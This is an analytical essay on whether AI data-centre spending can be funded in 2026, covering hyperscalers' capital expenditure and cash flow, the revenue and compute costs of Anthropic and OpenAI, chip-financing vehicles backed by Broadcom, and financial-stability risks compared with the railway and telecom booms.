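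Events since then have mostly supported the objections. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is three times its 2025 total, well above the essay's growth rate. The essay's date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was late 2029 or 2030, but in its 2026 list Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The site had no computing capacity at the time, so the date could still slip.

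The largest uncertainty is whether investors wait for one site to prove profitable before funding a larger one. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026. If investors keep funding larger sites before the previous ones have proved profitable, the waiting periods overlap. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the final lead time would be only 1.8 years longer than the first. OpenAI would then reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2032, three years earlier than the essay's estimate.

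## Can the companies' own income pay for the growth?

Investors matter to these plans because the largest builders have begun to spend more cash than they earn. In the year to September 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $209 billion. A year later the figure was $62 billion, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft took in more cash than it spent.

### Capital expenditure in 2026

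The four companies' capital expenditure came to just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's October tally. That was 84% more than a year earlier.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 |
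| **Total** | **210.2** | **84%** | **720–740** |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter. Their plans in January added up to about $640 billion. Only Microsoft has lowered its figure since July, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's plan includes robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The Amazon and Microsoft figures also include finance leases, which let a company use equipment now and pay for it over several years.

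### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that the largest builders would soon run out of free cash flow. It took operating cash flow and cash capital expenditure from the filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, leaving out finance leases because they involve little cash at signing. It fitted an exponential trend to the five companies' quarterly totals for each measure, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026.

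Capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so the ratio of spending to cash flow was growing about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38). At that rate, companies that spend three quarters of their cash flow would be spending all of it in about eleven months. Epoch AI's trend lines for spending and cash flow crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

The date depends somewhat on the method. When Epoch AI started the cash-flow trend at different points from early 2022 onwards, the crossing fell between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed the crossing by about a quarter, since Amazon, for example, collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

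The third-quarter results support the prediction. Fitzgerald's 12-month total of free cash flow for the four companies other than Oracle fell by $88 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025, so their free cash flow was $88 billion lower than in the same quarter a year earlier. The four had averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was close to that average, their combined free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was negative, at roughly -$36 billion.

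Oracle would add to the shortfall. Its capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. On trend, Alphabet's lines would have crossed in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. Instead, Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's followed in the third quarter, at minus $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Amazon's lines were due to cross in mid-2026, and its free cash flow for the 12 months to September was minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's don't cross until 2028, and the company expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its financial year ending in June 2027.

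One quarter's cash flow can be misleading, however. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion even though its operating profit rose 30% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Inventories of its AI chips, unpaid customer bills, taxes and other short-term items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, operating cash flow would have been about $60 billion, and free cash flow about $8 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. But Alphabet's guidance implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, which would exceed even that higher operating cash flow.

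In August, the credit-rating agency S&P forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would together have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and wouldn't recover until 2029. According to a Chinese news summary, 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), S&P sees 2028 as a possible turning point, with revenue growing faster and capital spending growing more slowly.

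The companies could end the shortfall sooner by holding their spending steady. Alphabet's operating cash flow would need to rise 21% to cover spending of $51.4 billion a quarter, and at Epoch AI's trend rate for the group that would take about a year. The companies can't keep raising their spending by 70% a year from operating cash flow that grows by 23% a year.

If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, as it has since 2023, spending growth of 70% a year lets companies buy about 2.5 times as much new compute each year as the year before. This matches the recent growth in AI chip sales. If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, they could buy about 1.8 times as much. Compute would still grow quickly, but a developer that wanted to quadruple its own capacity would have to take far more compute from other users.

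### Profits and depreciation

All five hyperscalers remain profitable because depreciation reduces profit much more slowly than equipment purchases use cash. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while its capital expenditure rose 114%.

The expected lives of Alphabet's assets give a rough estimate of the depreciation to come. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If the same split applies to all $51.4 billion of the quarter's purchases, and the data centres last 20 years, those purchases will add about $6.5 billion a year to depreciation. That is about $1.6 billion a quarter, or nearly a fifth of the current quarterly charge.

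Microsoft's costs will also arrive sooner than they used to. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), about 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips. A year earlier, the share was half. Microsoft can start earning money from chips quickly, but it has to replace them sooner than longer-lived assets.

Net profit has become an even worse guide to what the companies can afford. Alphabet made $112 billion in the second quarter, but 69% of that was unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income that quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Neither company can spend such gains on construction unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

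### What the developers earn

The hyperscalers have profitable older businesses to support their AI spending, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that Anthropic was profitable in only one of its past seven quarters, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

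Compute costs explain most of the improvement in Anthropic's finances, and also its return to a loss. Spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had reserved much of its capacity in advance, so its revenue could grow faster than its costs. It then needed more capacity than it had reserved, and its compute bill for the third quarter rose to nearly $10 billion. That was more than for the whole first half of the year, and about 58% of revenue.

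Excluding stock-based pay and the charges for its donation programme, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15%. The margin was down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan reported.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It told investors that revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but these losses exclude stock-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*).

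OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its total revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, covers its compute costs. Together the two companies had revenue of about $27 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, and an adjusted operating loss of roughly $8.4 billion.

### How much cloud income comes from these developers?

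What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on rented compute is revenue for other companies, often hyperscalers. Comparing the developers' compute bills with the hyperscalers' cloud results gives a rough idea of how much of the hyperscalers' income depends on the developers.

AWS's revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue was about $110 billion, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier.

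OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $22.5 billion on compute in the quarter, equal to a fifth of the three clouds' revenue. This estimate uses OpenAI's quarterly average for the year. The two companies' spending had risen by about $16 billion in a year, equal to two fifths of the clouds' revenue growth.

These shares could be too high, because some of the $22.5 billion goes to Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX instead of the three large clouds. They could also be too low, because other businesses buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through AWS and Microsoft, and that revenue also depends on the developers. Google also sells complete systems of its AI chips. If a financing company buys these systems to lease to a developer, Google records the sale well before the developer has paid for them.

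The developers must account for well over a fifth of the cloud companies' AI revenue, because much of the $110 billion comes from ordinary storage, databases and business software.

Long contracts prolong this dependence. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). That is equivalent to about 7% of the $677 billion of signed commercial business that Microsoft has yet to deliver.

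### What would pay back $1 trillion?

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centres. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so the money buys about 26 gigawatts. The table uses Alphabet's split between servers and buildings, with servers lasting six years and buildings 20. It also uses AWS's operating margin of 39% and the 55% of revenue that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic came close to breaking even.

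| | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers and networks | 650 ÷ 6 | 108 |
| Depreciation of buildings | 350 ÷ 20 | 18 |
| Running costs | 26.3 × 0.9 | 24 |
| **Revenue at which the owner breaks even** | 108 + 18 + 24 | **150** |
| Owner's revenue with AWS's margin | 150 ÷ 0.613 | 245 |
| **Developers' revenue if compute takes 55% of it** | 245 ÷ 0.55 | **445** |

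At $150 billion a year, the owner recovers the purchase price but earns nothing for lenders or shareholders. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at $8.5 billion per gigawatt, including a normal return on the investment. For the full $1 trillion, that comes to $224 billion a year, fairly close to the $245 billion reached with AWS's margin.

The $445 billion would have to come on top of the $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, because that revenue has to pay for the compute they already use. If they were the only customers, their revenue would have to grow about fivefold. It grew about 47% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, fivefold growth would take just over a year. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take almost two and a half years, or two fifths of the servers' accounting life.

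OpenAI and Anthropic won't be the only customers. Meta uses its data centres to sell advertising, and other businesses rent cloud capacity for their own purposes. Cloud revenue from all customers is therefore a broader test. Gerut cites an estimate that technology companies spent $404 billion on infrastructure in 2025. By the method in the table, an investment of that size needs about $99 billion of extra cloud revenue a year. The three clouds' annualised revenue rose by $157 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

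That comparison is generous in one respect, because about two fifths of the increase could have come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the rise in their compute bills, the increase would be $92 billion, slightly less than the required amount. The investment therefore appears to be covering its cost, but only if the developers can keep paying their bills.

The test also becomes much harder if companies spend $1 trillion every year. By the sixth year, they would be depreciating six years of server purchases at once, and their annual costs would reach about $900 billion. At the same margins, developers would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue, a little over 2% of the world's current output.

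### The case for expecting enough revenue

The builders' best evidence is that they can't meet demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said customers were "gobbling" up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. AWS's results are consistent with this. Its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year while its revenue grew at the fastest rate in nearly five years, a combination that would be hard to achieve with many idle machines.

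This shortage doesn't prove that the final customers will cover the cost. OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of compute and pays for some of it with investors' money. If investors stopped covering its losses, OpenAI would have to raise prices or use less compute, and part of the shortage would disappear even if people found AI just as useful.

Optimists can also point to revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He expects its growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Even if growth stayed at the third quarter's slower rate of 47% per quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

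Anthropic itself told investors that it doesn't expect comparable growth to continue, and its positive cash flow came before its compute bill jumped. OpenAI's forecasts have been unreliable. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. These companies have grown so fast that small changes in the assumed growth rate produce very different answers, so neither optimists nor sceptics can rely much on extrapolation.

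### The case for doubt

The payback calculation assumes that servers will earn money for six years. If they do so for only three, their annual depreciation doubles and the owner's break-even revenue rises from $150 billion to about $258 billion. With the other assumptions unchanged, developers would need about $765 billion of revenue instead of $445 billion. Older chips can become uneconomic while they still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space.

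So far, though, newer models haven't made existing chips worthless, and their rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. But capacity has been short throughout the boom, and the companies bought most of their AI servers only recently, so nobody has yet seen how much a four-year-old chip earns when new ones are easy to rent.

Falling prices for AI models could make growth harder to fund even if the chips last. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but that was only 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, and greater use far outweighed it. Costs are falling too. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But lower costs protect a developer's margin only if competitors don't pass their own savings on to customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI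 sell similar products to many of the same businesses.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is that much of the investment depends on a few large customers whose own customers have promised them much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its capacity even if demand falls, while its customers can leave at any time. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute.

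If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped paying during the present shortage, a data-centre owner could probably find another tenant. But the two companies are most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is lower than expected everywhere, and the owner would then be looking for a new tenant at the same time as its competitors.

Anthropic's payment schedule shows how much revenue growth it is counting on. Of its $895.4 billion of commitments, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. To keep compute at 55% of revenue while making those payments, Anthropic would need revenue of about $211 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate.

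Anthropic could get through a year or two of disappointing sales without defaulting, because it has large reserves. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Those reserves came almost entirely from investors, so even one of the fastest-growing companies in history relies on outside money to ensure it can meet its commitments.

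## How far can borrowing and outside investment extend it?

Investors already pay for a large part of the construction. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that the five hyperscalers' new debt equalled 9% of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. By then they owed about $700 billion in total.

### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers borrow mainly by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to issue $250 billion of debt in their 2026 financial years and $420 billion in 2027. Most have room for this borrowing, since total debt at every hyperscaler except Oracle is at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle has borrowed far more heavily to build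 capacity for OpenAI, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

Many data-centre developers depend on junk (high-yield) bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that AI-related borrowers had sold about $55 billion of these bonds in 2026 by October.

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares. In June, Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of new shares, the largest such sale by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion of this, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, is for general purposes such as data centres. The rest mainly covers tax on employees' share awards. That $44.75 billion would fund less than three months of capital expenditure at Alphabet's current rate.

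Investment funds and insurers also lend directly to companies, without a public bond sale. This lending, called private credit, has financed some of the largest AI deals. The private credit market had $1.6 trillion of assets, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026).

A hyperscaler can also rent a building that someone else has paid for. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that the five companies don't yet report as liabilities. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the 2027 financial year.

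In a joint venture, the future tenant provides part of the money. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta's share is about $8.2 billion, and other investors and lenders provide the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana.

Finally, developers can sell their own shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion (董, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*) and filed for a stock-market listing in October. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had already raised $75 billion in its own listing, or $86.2 billion with extra shares (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). FactSet expects OpenAI to list in 2027.

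### A $34.5 billion loan for Google's chips

Anthropic's largest completed chip financing shows how a young company can get equipment it couldn't buy outright. The deal covers more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom sells and helps design. Epoch AI traced how the money moves.

A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows $34.5 billion, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment company Apollo, provided $0.8 billion of equity and owns the vehicle, according to 董. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the equipment that secures it. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.

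The vehicle's debt has three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 debt. The buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's own insurance business, which needs steady income to pay pensions.

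The average interest rate is about 6%. If the vehicle borrowed the full $34.5 billion at once and repaid it in five equal annual payments, each payment would be about $8.2 billion. That is around a fifth of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom then covers what those lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left after the others are repaid.

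Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B. If the racks sell for $21 billion, the A lenders are repaid in full, the B lenders get $1 billion and Broadcom pays nothing. If the racks sell for $12 billion, Broadcom pays $8 billion and the B lenders lose all $3 billion.

### What is the backstop worth?

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders. On $24 billion of debt, this saves Anthropic up to $660 million a year while the full amount is outstanding. It would be wrong to credit the whole saving to Broadcom, however, because A2 has two advantages over B:

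gap in interest rates = value of being repaid first + value of the backstop

Being repaid first is valuable even without a backstop. In the second example above, the A lenders would still have recovered $12 billion of their $20 billion, or 60%, and the B lenders nothing. The backstop is therefore worth less than 2.75 points. We can't tell how much less, because the deal has no class with A2's priority but no backstop.

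The upper bound is slightly uncertain because sources disagree on the price of the B debt. 董 reports that it sold at face value, but 张, in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*, says that it sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. Buying at that discount would raise the B lenders' return above the stated interest by roughly half a percentage point, which would raise the upper bound to a little over 3 points.

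### The buildings

Five project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the sites that Fluidstack is renting to house Anthropic's chips. The loans range from $1.3 billion for 168 megawatts at Abernathy to $5.7 billion for 430 megawatts at Meridian Arc. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The developer TeraWulf is building one of the sites, Lake Mariner, and has promised to pay whatever it costs to finish it. Fluidstack's lease there lasts ten years, with two optional five-year extensions. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

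Lake Mariner's lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, probably because Google's support begins only when the lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. A separate $15 billion site for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas, has the same weakness. Bankers expect its bonds to be rated as junk because Google's support begins only when construction is complete, according to 董 in *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*.

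### Is financing likely to be the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. By then, lenders had committed nearly all of the $50 billion that Anthropic announced in 2025, when the company was much smaller. Anthropic only had to convince lenders that it would pay rent, without having to raise the purchase price itself. If it pays on time, later loans should be easier to arrange. Broadcom and the large investment companies Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers through 2028.

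The timing weakens this evidence. Epoch AI considers Anthropic a good test because lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue surged. But Apollo announced the TPU loan, about 70% of the total, in June 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of offering such a guarantee, according to 张. The $15.2 billion for buildings may be a better test of confidence in a small company, but Google had promised to absorb some of the losses on it.

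A larger deal in October supports Epoch AI's conclusion, though it was harder to arrange. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom chips, which another special purpose vehicle will lease to Anthropic. According to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, about $43.5 billion is senior debt supported by Broadcom. The other $19.5 billion or so has no such support. That is 31% of the total, compared with 13% in the first deal. Investors were therefore asked to put more than four times as much money at risk on Anthropic and its chips as before.

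董 reports in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* that some of the banks nearly withdrew because they thought the pay was too low for the risk, until Tan spent a weekend negotiating with them and offered higher interest and stronger protection. Blackstone committed $9 billion of the junior debt. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) calls Blackstone the only provider of the junior debt's "committed portion", which implies that the rest still needed buyers. The banks hope to sell about $21 billion of their share as bonds in early 2027, which will be a much better test of investor demand.

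Conditions worsened within two weeks. On 5 November, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost $2.5 trillion of market value. Some banks then told Reuters' sources that they were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from Google or Anthropic. The cloud firm Nebius had already dropped a planned high-yield bond sale, although it got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citi.

### Expensive money or no money?

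Higher interest rates alone wouldn't do much to stop companies from buying chips. Most of the payment on a five-year loan is principal, so raising the rate from 6% to 9% increases the annual payment by only 8%. For a building financed over 20 years, the same rate increase raises the payment by 26%.

Data-centre developers are therefore more exposed than the companies leasing chips. 董 gives the example of a project that needs to return 12% on its cost. Borrowing at nearly 12% would leave its owner almost no profit. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and pays 7.875% interest on their face value. The last four high-yield data-centre bond issues before that report were all sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten.

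Still, no large borrower had by then abandoned a deal over poor terms, and many developers cared more about finishing quickly than about the cost of debt. The large technology companies can also still borrow. They raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). But by then some AI bonds and loans were yielding more than 10%.

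Epoch AI's conclusion was still right in late October for frontier developers with strong backers, but it doesn't apply to the smaller cloud firms and developers that build much of the infrastructure. The November reports suggest that a backstop may no longer be enough to attract some lenders.

### How many loans can the suppliers guarantee?

Broadcom has good reason to guarantee loans that a cautious lender would refuse. A supplier that makes $10 billion on a sale can accept a one-in-ten chance of paying out $20 billion and still gain $8 billion on average. A lender earning 5.75% can't accept that risk. Broadcom's willingness to support Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's creditworthiness than a lender's willingness would be.

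Broadcom's capacity to make these payments is also limited. If Anthropic defaulted on the second deal, Broadcom would owe the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and the sale price of the racks. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. The two backstops have a combined maximum of over $70 billion, though the first will be shrinking while the second grows. In May, Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash and $65 billion of debt.

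The full 20-gigawatt plan could involve about $700 billion of chips, according to 张. If 69% of the financing needed Broadcom's support, as in the October deal, the company would have to guarantee about $480 billion. Repayments would reduce that amount over time, but it is still hard to see how Broadcom could guarantee so much. Either lenders will have to accept much more risk without a guarantee, or companies with more cash will have to provide one.

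S&P called the first backstop slightly negative for Broadcom's credit. Moody's, another rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk. The main danger is that the guarantees would come due at the same time. A slump in demand that made Anthropic default would also reduce the price of used chips and Broadcom's sales.

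### How much would investors have to provide?

How much borrowing and outside investment the hyperscalers need depends mainly on how fast they keep raising their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were spending at an annual rate of about $840 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose their operating cash flow starts at the same level and grows 23% a year, the recent trend for the hyperscalers as a group.

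| Growth in spending | Annual gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year (recent trend) | $395 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 37% a year | $120 billion | $310 billion | $600 billion |

The $420 billion of debt that Goldman forecasts for 2027 would roughly cover the first year's gap at the recent trend, but not the second year's. A gap of $1.2 trillion a year is about three quarters of all the money private credit funds now manage. These figures exclude dividends, repayments of old debt and the funding OpenAI and Anthropic need for themselves.

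Fitzgerald expects something closer to the slower rate. He thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, roughly 37% more than in 2026. At that rate, investors could plausibly fill the gap for several years. If price-performance also keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the amount of compute the companies buy would still double each year. Borrowing could therefore support rapid growth for some time, but it would add only a year or two if spending kept growing at its faster recent pace.

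### Long-term promises

Companies also commit future money by signing purchase contracts. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of purchases, including equipment, inventory and energy. It had another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that hadn't started. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments were about $895 billion. Adding the two totals would count some compute twice, since Anthropic pays Google for capacity that Google must first buy or build.

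These contracts exist because supply is scarce and takes years to expand. A chipmaker is more willing to build a new plant if it has firm orders, and the buyer gets a place in the queue. In exchange, the buyer takes on the risk that demand will be lower than expected.

In a hypothetical example, Anthropic promises Google $10 billion over five years, and Google orders $6 billion of equipment to provide the service. One of Google's suppliers then borrows $3 billion for a factory. If Anthropic's customers leave, Anthropic still owes the $10 billion. If it can't pay, Google still owes the $6 billion, and if Google cancels its order, the supplier still has to repay its loan. The loss passes from one company to the next until it reaches one that can afford it.

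Alphabet can probably absorb a large loss because its advertising business is very profitable. But it owns about 14% of Anthropic, sells it compute and guarantees the rent on its data centres. One bad year at Anthropic could therefore reduce the value of Alphabet's stake, cut Google Cloud's revenue and trigger the rent guarantees at the same time.

Contracts can also break down before anyone runs out of money. In 2026 Oracle tried to escape or postpone its obligations to the developer of a New Mexico site by claiming that a delay in getting electricity was beyond its control. 董 reports that people familiar with the $18 billion loan for the site said Oracle would still have to pay the rent. Even so, one banker thought the dispute might make lenders demand stricter terms elsewhere.

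### Could an AI crash become a financial crisis?

In April, the International Monetary Fund thought that a fall in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability, The New Arab reported. But it warned that AI companies were relying more on circular financing, in which suppliers and investors fund customers who then buy from them. Several large private credit companies, including Apollo and Blackstone, had also limited withdrawals from some of their funds.

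By October the IMF was more worried. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe the IMF's review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The recipients got about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of them got into trouble, its suppliers would lose expected sales, their shares in it would fall in value, and the debt in the deals would become less secure.

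According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF said an AI downturn would threaten the whole financial system only if other weaknesses amplified it. The IMF did not predict a crisis, but it recommended limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, and on funds that promise investors quick withdrawals while holding loans that are hard to sell.

According to AskFuzz, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in its annual report that AI spending was growing faster than earnings and free cash flow. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, has said that large sales of technology bonds are drawing investors away from government debt and helping push up Treasury yields. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England have also pointed to the lack of transparency in AI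 financing.

Losses could reach the public through insurers such as Athene, or through banks that can't sell the loans they have made. Large banks spent months trying to sell more than $50 billion of debt on data centres leased to Oracle. JPMorgan's known exposure looks manageable for a bank of its size. The property category that includes its data-centre loans was $29 billion at the end of September, or 12% of its commercial property lending. The risk from investors who borrowed to buy AI debt and shares is harder to measure. If prices fall, those investors could be forced to sell other assets too.

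### Railways and telecoms

The BIS compared the current optimism with Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. Both booms left useful infrastructure, but many of the people who financed it lost heavily. The historical figures below are approximate.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | 7% at its peak | A little over 1% at its peak | A little over 2% of US GDP |
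| Main sources of money | Shares paid for in instalments | Bonds, shares, bank loans and suppliers' loans | Companies' own cash, with a growing share of debt |
| What the boom left | 6,000 miles of track by 1850 | Fibre-optic cable, mostly unused at first | Buildings, power connections and chips |

The AI figure uses the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It includes some foreign sites but leaves out many other builders. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the figure will rise to about 3%, more than twice the telecom peak but less than half the railway peak.

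Railway investors usually paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. When prices fell, many still had to pay the rest for shares now worth much less. Purchase commitments have a similar effect today, though they fall mainly on companies instead of households.

Broadcom's role more closely resembles that of equipment makers in the telecom boom. Companies such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telecom companies, which used it to buy their products. When the customers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and future sales. Broadcom has promised to cover losses instead of lending the money itself, and it can have the chips sold first to recover part of the debt. Most of the AI boom's largest spenders also have profitable older businesses, which many of the failed telecom companies lacked.

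The biggest difference is how long the assets last. Railway lines carried traffic for generations, and internet companies later used the telecom industry's spare fibre cheaply. About two thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on equipment that the company expects to last only six years. If a crash left data centres idle for several years, anyone who bought them would get valuable buildings and power connections but would probably have to replace most of the chips.

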